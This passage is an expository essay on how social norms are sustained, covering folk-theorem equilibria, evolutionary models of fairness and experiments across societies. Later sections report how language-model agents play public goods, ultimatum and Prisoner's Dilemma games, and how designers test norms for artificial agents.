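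In *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006) therefore doubt that first-time players are maximising anything, whether money or a utility that includes fairness. They think these players follow whatever norm the setting brings to mind, but give it up if it costs them money and they have enough time to learn. The first defence instead treats a refusal in the ultimatum game as the responder's best choice given what she wants.

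This defence also suggests why practice lowers contributions to public goods but hardly changes ultimatum offers. Contributing is not an equilibrium of the public goods game for people who want money, so they can learn to contribute less. In the ultimatum game every split is a Nash equilibrium, so people who arrive with a norm of equal division may already be playing one.

Binmore and Swierzbinski concede that some players like to punish free riders, but argue that a very slight liking is enough to sustain full contribution. With the punishments used in the 16 cities, a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute everything gains 12, but loses 18 if each of the others spends 2 tokens on punishing him. Full contribution is then an equilibrium as long as everyone is willing to spend 2 tokens on punishing the worst free rider, and nobody has to spend them while everyone contributes.

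### The folk theorem

Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players of a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves. This holds even if they don't care about fairness, provided the game has no known last round.

In the public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.4, suppose everyone contributes *c* tokens each round until someone contributes less, and nothing after that. Let *δ* be the weight a player gives to a token in the next round compared with a token now. *δ* is below 1 if she is impatient, or if the game may end before the next round.

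If everyone complies, each player earns 20 + 0.6*c* per round. A player who keeps all her tokens earns 20 + 1.2*c* once and 20 in every later round. She does at least as well by complying if

(20 + 0.6*c*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 20 + 1.2*c* + 20*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5. By cheating she gains 0.6*c* now and loses 0.6*c* in every later round, so *c* cancels out. The threat is credible because once the others have stopped contributing, each player does best to stop too. The strategies are therefore subgame-perfect.

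Other norms can be equilibria in the same way:

| Norm | A contributor earns per round | A contributor who cheats earns in that round | Lowest *δ* that sustains the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 tokens | 32 | 44 | 0.5 |
| All four give 5 tokens | 23 | 26 | 0.5 |
| Three give 20, one is exempt | 24 | 36 | 0.75 |
| Two give 20, two are exempt | 16 | 28 | None |

The last norm fails however patient people are, because a player can guarantee herself 20 tokens by keeping them. The theorem allows many other norms. A norm of giving 5 tokens is as stable as a norm of giving 20, although it leaves everyone 9 tokens worse off per round, and even a norm that exempts one person can last. Andreozzi points out that a repeated game always involves some bargaining, because players prefer different equilibria. Binmore therefore needs more than the theorem to explain why a society has one norm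 rather than another.

### Choosing among the equilibria

In his 2009 book *The Bounds of Reason*, Herbert Gintis compares a norm to a choreographer who tells each player what to do. He bases this comparison on correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal recommending an action, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs.

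Suppose two drivers reach a crossing together. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 2, and a driver who waits gets 0. If both go, they crash and get −10 each. Without a signal, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to go with a probability of one in six, and both then get 0 on average. A traffic light that is equally likely to show green to either driver, and red to the other, gives each of them 1 on average. Neither gains by disobeying it, because a driver who ignores a red light crashes and one who ignores a green light gives up 2. A norm of giving way to the right can coordinate the drivers without a light.

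A signal explains how people coordinate, but not why they follow that signal instead of another. Correlated equilibrium adds to the possible outcomes, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. A signal also gives someone who wants only money no reason to contribute in a public goods game played once, because giving nothing is her dominant strategy. Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral Game Theory and Sociology*, holds that people absorb norms as they grow up and come to value following them, so his full account also needs the first defence.

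Binmore thinks evolution gave people a shared way of choosing an equilibrium, in which they ask how they would divide things if they were equally likely to be any of the people involved. Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, objects that everyday fairness contains many conflicting standards, such as need, merit, equal shares and first come, first served. She finds it more plausible that each standard developed for a particular kind of problem, and that philosophers tried to reconcile them much later.

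Another possibility is competition between societies, which Seabright (2006) discusses in an essay on Binmore. Such competition would favour giving 20 tokens over 5, but it is less reason to expect any particular division of a fixed sum.

### How fair offers could evolve

*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) simulated a population of 100 players, each with a fixed offer and a minimum demand. In each generation, every player took each role about 50 times. Players who earned more left more offspring, who inherited their strategies with small random changes. The offspring can also represent people who imitate successful players. When proposers knew nothing about responders, offers and demands fell almost to zero.

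In a second version, some players heard about each accepted offer. A proposer who knew that a responder had accepted a low amount offered her no more than that. When enough players heard about each accepted offer, offers and demands rose to nearly half.

The difference arises because, without information, responders who would accept a low offer do as well as those who would refuse it, as long as everyone makes high offers. Responders who accept anything can therefore become common by chance, and proposers then earn more by making low offers. With information, responders who accept a low offer get worse offers later, so those who refuse have an advantage. Similarly, Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and punishment*, found that punishment and reward produced cooperation in simplified public goods games only when players had reputations.

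The model is better at explaining why responders benefit from refusing low offers than why people settle on an even split. Nowak and colleagues assumed that nobody demands more as a responder than they would keep as a proposer. Without this assumption, well-informed proposers end up offering almost everything. The model also depends on reputations, which anonymous experiments exclude, so it supports Binmore's view only if players bring their willingness to refuse from outside the experiment.

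Rand, Tarnita and colleagues proposed a mechanism for fair offers that doesn't depend on reputations in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013). Random changes keep introducing responders who refuse low offers, and selection removes them slowly if refusing costs little. Proposers then face a range of minimum demands. If these are spread evenly between nothing and 40% of the money, a proposer who offers 20% succeeds half the time and earns 40% on average, while one who offers 40% always succeeds and earns 60%. In an experiment, they also found that people made higher offers and demands when they were less certain how successful others had been.

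Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, doubt that this mechanism is strong enough. If selection is weak, the model predicts very little, and if it is strong, the model needs implausibly frequent random changes to produce the offers people make in experiments. They also argue that responders who refuse an offer are knowingly giving up money to get even with the proposer, not failing to learn what pays.

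### What people learn with practice

Binmore and colleagues produced norms in a laboratory at the University of Michigan. Two players each demanded a share, and got it only if their demands were compatible. Subjects first practised ten times against robots that steered different groups towards different divisions, then played thirty games with people from their own group. They began with the division they had practised, but every group ended at an efficient equilibrium, which differed between groups. When the experimenters asked afterwards what was fair, subjects tended to name the division their group had reached.

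This is good evidence that people can come to see an equilibrium as fair because they are used to it. It is also a reason not to treat their approval as independently justifying the norm, because they would probably have approved of a different division if their group had settled on it.

A later bargaining experiment that Binmore and Swierzbinski describe fits the theory less well. The theory predicted either 4 for each player or 8 for the first and 2 for the second, depending on which player lost more from delay. Subjects practised eight times against a computer before playing 16 games with each other. Those who had practised an unequal division moved steadily towards equality when the theory predicted it, but those who had practised the equal division hardly moved when the theory predicted 8 and 2.

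Binmore and Swierzbinski suggest that some people learn slowly and stay attached to what they think is fair. That could be true, but a preference for equality would also explain why people moved towards the equal division more readily than away from it.

The decline in contributions in public goods games supports Binmore. Andreozzi and his colleagues had players fill in the table of conditional contributions in every round of an experiment. Most were conditional cooperators at first, but by the tenth round about 60% were purely selfish. Players' answers changed even though the table specified what the others would contribute, so falling expectations alone can't explain the decline.

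The restart effect is harder for him to explain, because people contribute again after they have apparently learned not to. Andreozzi replies that a few early contributions cost only a few cents, so players have little incentive to unlearn the habit.

Laboratory experiments on the ultimatum game may be too short to test the theory. In one simulation, proposers began by offering about $33 out of $40, and the population took some 5,000 rounds to move far from that division. Offers eventually settled at $10. Most experiments last about ten rounds, so a lack of change in people's behaviour is little evidence against Binmore's claim that play converges to Nash equilibrium in the long run. But *Cooperation in and out of the lab* (Guala, 2010) concludes that laboratory evidence doesn't support the claim either. Guala still thinks that real institutions rely on the kind of self-interested reciprocity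 Binmore describes.

### Do people know when they won't meet again?

Gintis denies that people cooperate in one-shot games because they confuse them with repeated ones. He calls many of these people strong reciprocators, meaning that they cooperate if others do and punish those who don't, even when they can't expect to gain from it later. Players change their behaviour in predictable ways when an experiment lets them build a reputation, and interviews show that they understood when a game was one-shot. Gintis also points out that people in market societies deal with strangers all the time, so one-shot meetings are familiar to them.

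Other experiments support him. Akdeniz and van Veelen report that people can accurately tell which games are likely to continue. They also describe an ultimatum experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher in which proposers could sometimes see which offers a responder had accepted before. Responders demanded more when their decisions were visible, but they still rejected some offers when their decisions were hidden.

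These results refute the claim that people can't tell the two kinds of game apart. Binmore can reply that a habit may persist even when we know it is useless, and he compares players to a sailor who still rolls with the waves after coming ashore. But the more quickly people adjust to everything else about the game, the harder it is to believe that they refuse money only out of habit. If they still refused it after long practice, fully understanding the cost, such a habit would differ little in practice from a preference.

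Refusals could also have evolved without repeated meetings. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that a person who is committed to refusing low offers gets better ones even from a stranger, if the stranger can recognise the commitment. In one study, people who saw only photographs guessed better than chance who had refused an unfair offer. If Akdeniz and van Veelen are right, the disposition to refuse may suit one-shot games.

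### Different societies, different equilibria

Binmore predicts that first-time players will follow the equilibrium their own society uses in similar everyday situations. The results from small-scale societies generally fit this prediction, especially the Orma's use of their *harambee* rule. Weber and colleagues' evidence from four countries also fits, because people with the same conditional strategy can sustain high or low contributions, depending on what they expect.

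But the folk theorem allows so many norms that almost any difference between societies would fit the prediction. To test it properly, researchers would have to identify the local norm, and how people enforce it, before they run the game.

The Tsimane are a harder case. Their proposers probably offered more than they needed to, which would mean their behaviour was not an equilibrium of the laboratory game for people who wanted money. It may still have been an equilibrium of village life, where stingy people can lose friends or help. If so, Tsimane proposers should gradually offer less as they gain experience with anonymous partners, but the experiment lasted only one round, so it could not test this.

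### Why a norm seems binding

According to Anderson, repeated games explain only some of the cooperation people show, and don't explain why people think they ought to cooperate. A traveller who eats at several branches of Burger King can punish the company for a bad meal only because she regards the branches as one organisation. If she didn't, each visit would be a one-shot game. Somebody must already have persuaded the branches to act together, which was itself a problem of cooperation.

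She also doubts that the threat of punishment is the basic reason people obey norms, because punishing is costly and people seldom punish those who fail to punish. People sometimes even have norms against enforcement, as when it is rude to point out someone's rudeness. Among Swiss taxpayers, neither the chance of being caught nor the size of the penalty predicts how much tax they evade.

The objection that punishing others leaves the punisher worse off is weaker against the folk theorem than against other theories of punishment. In the public goods example, people punish by keeping their own tokens, which is their best choice once everyone else does the same. But this kind of punishment works poorly against offences such as dropping litter, where one act barely harms anyone and the rest of the community would gain nothing by dropping litter too.

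Her main argument concerns motives. The economist Robert Sugden asks why a passenger on a crowded train doesn't take the seat of someone who has gone to the toilet, and answers that the other passengers would resent it on that person's behalf. Anderson replies that if people can resent a wrong done to somebody else, they can also reproach themselves for doing one, so the passenger has a reason to leave the seat alone even if nobody is watching. Similarly, a model that shows how equal division evolves may explain why an unequal division is unexpected, but it doesn't explain why we call it unfair.

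Anderson's own explanation draws on Margaret Gilbert's idea of a group whose members think of themselves as "we". A child who sees herself as part of a family, and housework as something the family does together, has a reason to do her share without payment or punishment. On this account, people obey a norm because they accept the group's authority to decide how its members should act.

Binmore can accept much of this as a description of what people feel, as he does with the honest shopkeeper. He and Anderson disagree about whether those feelings help sustain a norm. Anderson cites the economist Timur Kuran's account of communist Eastern Europe, where people obeyed norms that few still believed in, because each person thought the others believed in them. Once everyone knew that nobody did, the norms collapsed. She infers that sanctions can't last unless at least an influential group accepts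 the norm. A game theorist could reply that people also stopped expecting punishment, and so moved to a different equilibrium. The collapse fits both explanations, because people's beliefs about the norm and their fear of punishment changed together.

In *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games* (2024), Ross, Stirling and Tummolini treat norms as social facts that people find already in place and that often outlast individual preferences. A norm that people at first obey only out of fear may gradually change what they want, until they follow it willingly. Incentives could then explain how the norm began, and acceptance why it continues.

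## Language-model agents in the same games

A large language model is a program trained on human writing that produces text in reply to a prompt. Researchers can make one play a game by describing the rules in the prompt and treating the reply as a move. Some want a cheap substitute for human subjects, and others want to know how these agents will behave when companies let them buy and negotiate for people. So far the agents do not reliably play like people or like money-maximisers, and their play can change greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from preprints, which have not yet passed peer review.

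### Twelve models compared with people

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), a preprint from August, compared the behaviour of twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card with the results of human experiments. Groups of four agents, all running the same model, played the public goods game for ten rounds, with 20 points each per round and a marginal per capita return of 0.4. Agents also played ultimatum and dictator games, and a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Lahno's version.

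The human benchmarks were a contribution of 50% in the first round and 15% in the last, an ultimatum offer of 40% and a dictator gift of 28%. Before the first run, Bin Tareaf set margins of 10 percentage points for contributions and 5 for offers and gifts. A model counted as matching people if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between its average and the human benchmark lay inside the margin. Llama 3.1, for example, contributed an average of 55% in the first round over 30 runs. The interval for its difference from the human benchmark runs from about 2 to 8 points, so it counted as a match.

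In the table, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, round 10 | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 0% | 95% | 49% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
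| Qwen2.5 14B | 57% | 79% | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 48% | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 50% | 89% | 7% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% | 100% | 22% |
| Phi-3 mini | 53% | 79% | 83% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% | 100% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% | 94% | 47% |
| R1-Distill 7B | too few runs | too few runs | 73% | 20% |
| *Human benchmark* | *50%* | *15%* | *20–50%* | *40%* |

Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people's contributions in the first round, but none matched them in the last. Seven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, and three contributed the same amount. Only Qwen3 32B contributed less, giving nothing in the last round, as a money-maximiser would.

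The first-round match is weak evidence that the models resemble people, because half is also the midpoint of the range. A program that always chose the middle number would match people in the first round but not in the last.

We also cannot call a model selfish or cooperative in general. Although the public goods game and the Prisoner's Dilemma have the same structure, Qwen3 4B contributed everything to the public good but never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Qwen3 32B did nearly the opposite.

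Only Qwen2.5 14B matched the average human offer in the ultimatum game, and no model matched the average dictator gift. However, the ultimatum test is so strict that many human groups would fail it too. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58% in the human experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, and eight of the twelve models fall within that range. A model that doesn't match the overall average may therefore still play like some groups of people. The lack of a decline in the models' public goods contributions is a more serious difference, because such a decline is one of the most common results in human experiments.

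### Why contributions don't fall

Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that follows the rule of a conditional cooperator. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, close to the human pattern. The rules of the game therefore don't prevent a decline, and a program can produce one without processing language.

In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found the same difference between people and language models. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 in six sizes, from 0.5B to 32B, and compared it with the St. Gallen students from the 16-city experiment. The students' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the model's average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every size.

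Yet the largest model looked like a conditional cooperator when Teo told it the others' average contribution and asked for its response. For each extra token in that average, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, depending on a setting that controls how random its replies are. Teo puts the human figure at 0.5 to 0.7. He concludes that the agents can respond to others but don't revise their expectations during the game.

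That doesn't follow from these two results alone. Suppose an agent contributes

*c* = *a* + 0.5 × (average contribution of the others).

If *a* is zero and everyone starts at 10 tokens, contributions fall to 5 in the next round and 2.5 in the round after that. If *a* is 5, they stay at 10, even though every agent responds fully to what the others did. To distinguish between the two explanations, we need to know how much the agents contribute when others contribute nothing and how strongly they respond when others contribute more.

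Teo has better evidence that the agents don't reason backwards from the end of the game. The 32B model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, which is consistent with the folk theorem. But when Teo told the model it was in the last round, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings.

The option to punish usually raises people's contributions, but in Bin Tareaf's experiment it lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53 percentage points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. He takes this to mean that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people, but falling contributions might also have provoked more punishment. Several models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, so their contributions had little room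 to rise.

### Differences between companies and versions

Bin Tareaf's results may not apply to larger commercial models. In the preprint *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. He calculated a cooperation rate from ten of these games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. It ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows results for four models in ten-round games.

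| Model | Cooperation after the opponent cooperated | Cooperation after the opponent defected | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 Nano's play almost exactly matched the money-maximising prediction. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated until the last round and then defected, which is the best way to earn points from an opponent who copies your previous move. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved like a conditional cooperator even in the last round, when people cooperate only about 10–20% of the time in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Affonso suggests the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

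Affonso concludes that which company made a model matters more than the model's size or generation. But he tested nine of the more advanced models only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, whereas the other 16 also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 32 percentage points more than the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, but its opponents had cooperated in 72% of earlier rounds, compared with 50% for Haiku's. If Haiku had faced opponents as cooperative as Opus's and responded to them in the same way as before, its cooperation rate would have been about 14 points higher. This adjustment is rough because opponents also respond to the model they are playing. The nine advanced models also played each opponent only once in each game, which makes their results less precise.

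The trends over time within a company's models are also uneven. Among OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. A company that replaces one version with another therefore can't assume that the new one will play the same way.

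*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), also a preprint, tested three small models on 121 games. Each game was a one-shot choice between cooperating and defecting, and the payoffs varied so that defecting was dominant in some games and cooperating in others. Llama 3.1 8B followed the human pattern closely, with a correlation of 0.89, and cooperated 40% of the time, compared with 48% for people. Qwen2.5 7B followed the Nash equilibrium. Mistral 7B cooperated 72% of the time and matched neither the human pattern nor the equilibrium.

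How closely Llama matched people depended on how the researchers prompted it. When they asked only for a choice, its answers looked almost random. The human pattern appeared after they guided it through several steps of reasoning and used Qwen to filter out answers with faulty logic. Bin Tareaf tested the same two sizes of Llama and Qwen without these steps, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Llama cooperated in 94% of rounds and Qwen in all of them, although mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The number of rounds may explain part of the difference, but the results don't justify concluding that Llama plays like people and Qwen plays Nash equilibria in general.

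### Does reasoning make agents more selfish?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a preprint, reports that models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer become free riders in public goods games. This may be because reasoning helps a model notice that contributing nothing is the dominant strategy.

Other results are mixed. When Bin Tareaf told Qwen3 8B to reason step by step, its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 99 percentage points. In Affonso's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without its reasoning mode and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model V3. These figures combine ten games, so there could be an effect in public goods games that they don't show. But they do show that reasoning doesn't make every model much less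 cooperative.

### Knowing what pays and doing it

A student who gives away ten dollars has ten dollars less to spend, but a language model can't spend the points it is given in a prompt. Researchers also often describe the payoffs without telling the model to maximise its own payoff. If the model contributes, it may be following a pattern from its training, and we have no reason to conclude that it is giving up something it wants.

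*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a preprint by Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), tested whether agents respond when the payoffs change. It used a variant of the public goods game in which contributions help prevent a loss. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining money with probability *p*.

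If each player contributes a fair share of 20, everyone keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore earns more on average by contributing nothing when *p* is below one-half, and by meeting the target when *p* is above one-half. When *p* is zero, there is no risk of loss, so contributing only reduces the players' earnings.

Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four contributed about the fair share at every positive level of risk, and four also contributed at zero risk. The researchers had told the models in the prompt that the group "must" reach the target, but more neutral wording hardly changed the results. When the researchers added that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Even then, only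 GPT-5.6 Luna moved from contributing little at low risk to contributing the fair share at high risk.

Several models could identify which strategy paid more at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed across those levels. Confusion about the payoffs therefore can't fully explain their play. Concern for the group can't explain contributions at zero risk either, because these benefited nobody.

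### Memory of earlier experiments

The training text of these models probably includes many papers about the games. A model that offers 40% in the ultimatum game may be reproducing a published result, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Researchers can test this by changing the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour is no longer profitable.

Bin Tareaf paid responders 40 points whenever they refused an offer. A responder who wants to maximize her points should then refuse anything below 40, whereas in the ordinary ultimatum game she should accept every positive offer. He gave each model a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points in both versions.

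Only R1-Distill, the one reasoning model, set its threshold correctly when refusing paid 40 points. It refused offers of 37 or less more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions of the game, even 10 points when refusing paid 40. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused almost every offer in the ordinary game, where refusing paid nothing, which on its own might look like a strong sense of fairness.

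Qwen3 32B had no clear threshold in the ordinary game. When refusal paid 40, it refused offers up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 or more. Bin Tareaf thinks the model had memorised the level at which people often refuse, about a third of the total. That is possible, but a slightly wrong rough calculation could produce the same behaviour.

He found clearer evidence of memory in a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating always earned more points than defecting. Qwen3 32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds, as players often do in the ordinary game.

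Researchers can also mistake other effects, such as the order of the options, for memory. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents met in random pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list of ten, which they all saw in the same order. With five of the models, every one of the first twenty pairs agreed, which could suggest that the agents were reproducing a convention from their training. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, these models still settled on a shared name, but took 75 to 129 meetings, compared with at most 50 before.

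Researchers can reduce the problem by predicting the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have registered predictions for new games with payoffs outside the range of the original experiment. If people then play as Llama did, the match can't be due to memorised results, though it may still be due to general patterns Llama learned from similar studies.

### Changes that should not matter

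Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at ten payoff scales (*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, accepted by *Interface Focus*). In the basic version, two cooperators each received a penalty of 2 and two defectors each received a penalty of 6. If only one player defected, that player received no penalty and the other received a penalty of 10. To change the scale, they multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000.

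If a player's utility is minus the penalty, multiplying every penalty by the same positive number changes no best response, so the set of equilibria stays the same. For example, defecting against a cooperator saves 2 in the basic version and 20 when the penalties are ten times larger, so it is the better choice in both. Yet cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt told them "You are selfish" than when it told them "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when told "You are cooperative".

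The effect of scale also differed between languages. But the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties and then told the agents to maximise a reward, so Han and colleagues can't attribute all of this difference to the language itself.

Some models are just as sensitive to wording in dictator games. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025), a preprint, tested eight models with ten neutral wordings each of the same request. Most models usually split the money equally, so they gave more than people do on average. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely did anything else. Qwen 2.5 7B was more often selfish, while Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away more than half.

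The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's request. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually made little difference, but DeepSeek's long prompt made several models more generous. Gemini gave away much more when the researchers called the currency "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin".

Human dictators also respond to context, but usually to differences that matter to people, such as whether they are giving or taking. It is hard to think of a norm that distinguishes "BTC" from "Bitcoin", or one that depends on the order in which a prompt lists two actions. Yet when Bin Tareaf reversed that order, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3 14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1.

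In his experiments, presenting the same information differently changed behaviour significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changing the content or settings, such as telling an agent to be selfish, did so in 56 of 111. A researcher can't know in advance which small change will matter, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another prompt with the same meaning.

An experimenter or designer therefore can't assume that a language-model agent will by default play the money-maximising equilibrium or play as people do. Some models come close to one or the other in particular games, but the same model may play quite differently in another game or with another prompt. The only safe way to find out is to test the model with the prompt and partners it will have in use, and to retest when any of these changes.

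## Equilibrium as a test of norms for artificial agents

Designers who can't count on agents to cooperate by default can give them norms to follow. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have looked for norms that agents will keep, often by testing whether a norm is an equilibrium. Others have built agents that copy the fairness people show in experiments. Both methods help designers predict what agents and people will do, but neither is enough to show that a norm is good.

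### From imposed laws to stable ones

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed that designers should decide on useful rules, such as traffic rules for mobile robots, before a system starts running. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, defined a social law as a restriction on the actions open to agents. A social law that leaves each agent only one action is a convention.

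One of their tests was whether a law raises the payoff that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator −3. Without a law, an agent can guarantee itself only −2, by defecting. A law requiring everyone to cooperate raises this to 1, so the law passes the test.

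Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of this game, because either agent could get 3 by defecting alone. The law passes because Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that a central authority, such as a system administrator, will enforce it once all the agents have accepted it.

This assumption is reasonable for robots that belong to one company, but less so when each agent has a different designer. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, therefore required that no agent gain by breaking a law the others keep. He assumed cautious agents, which compare actions by their worst possible result. The law of cooperation fails this test, because an agent that knows the other must cooperate can guarantee itself a payoff of 3 by defecting.

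Tennenholtz also showed that a law can be stable in games that have no stable convention. Suppose two robots can each take the left or the right corridor, or block the entrance. If they take the same corridor, robot A gets 2 and robot B gets 1. If they take different corridors, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If either blocks the entrance, both get 0. A convention that assigns each robot a corridor always leaves one of them with 1, and that robot would do better to switch. But a law that only bans blocking is stable, because it guarantees each robot at least 1 and a robot that blocks gets 0. Some games have no stable law, and finding a stable law can take an impractical amount of computation.

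Robert Axelrod used simulated evolution to study the stability of norms in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In his norms game, a player who breaks the norm gains 3 points and everyone else loses 1. Anyone who notices can give up 2 points to take 9 from the offender. Players with high scores have more offspring, who inherit their boldness in breaking the norm and their readiness to punish. The norm tended to collapse because players who left the punishing to others did better. It survived when players also punished those who had failed to punish. José Galán and Luis Izquierdo reran the simulations in 2005 and found that even this version could collapse if they ran it for longer or changed some settings slightly, so a norm that seems stable in a simulation may still fail later.

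### Evolving norms for a road junction

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2018), in *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems*, used a similar process to design norms automatically. Their program looks for norms that no agent would gain by replacing once everyone has adopted them. In their main example the agents are cars, and the program works as follows:

1. It simulates traffic without any norms and watches for collisions.
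2. After each new kind of collision, it records what the cars could see just beforehand and what they did. It treats this situation as a game.
3. It writes a set of competing norms for the game. At a junction these are "never give way", "give way to the left", "give way to the right" and "always give way".
4. It divides the norms equally among the cars, so that a quarter of them follow each one.
5. It runs the simulation again and records how well each norm does against the others.
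6. It increases the share of cars that follow the more successful norms and reduces the share that follow the rest.
7. It repeats steps 5 and 6 until one norm has taken over in each game and the shares stop changing.

The program runs all the games together because they affect each other. A car that gives way at a junction may be hit from behind if the next car doesn't keep its distance, so giving way becomes more successful as more cars adopt a norm of stopping behind others.

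In one of their examples, half the cars never give way and half give way to the left. The first norm has a fitness, or average success, of 0.25, and the second has a fitness of 0.528. The average fitness is 0.389, so the share of cars that give way to the left rises to

0.5 × 0.528/0.389 = 0.68.

Morales and colleagues tested the program on a simulated crossroads with up to 89 kinds of situation. They report that in some settings every run settled on a stable set of norms, and that the cars would then not do better by switching to any alternative set. But the cars always follow their current norm, so the program tests only whether they would do better with another norm on its list.

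Another problem is that the published formula for fitness multiplies a norm's average reward by the norm's share of the population, so a norm seems fitter just because it is common. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with Lahno's payoffs where 90% of agents cooperate, cooperators earn 2.7 on average and defectors earn 4.6, so defection should spread. But the formula gives cooperators a fitness of 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43 and defectors 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46 for each role, so cooperation would spread. The program may calculate fitness differently, but if it uses this formula, it could classify a norm as stable even though agents would gain by abandoning it.

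### Agents modelled on people

Other designers began with the results of human experiments. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, gave agents the preferences in Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, with an *α* of 0.6 and a *β* of 0.3. The agents then played 10,000 rounds of an ultimatum game over 100 points and learned by trial and error how much to demand.

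Responders with these preferences refuse any offer below

0.6/(1 + 2 × 0.6) = 27%.

On average, proposers learned to offer 27.7 of 100 points, just above this threshold. When responders could not refuse, proposers kept everything. Proposers with a *β* of 0.7 offered half even then, because *β* penalized them for being ahead.

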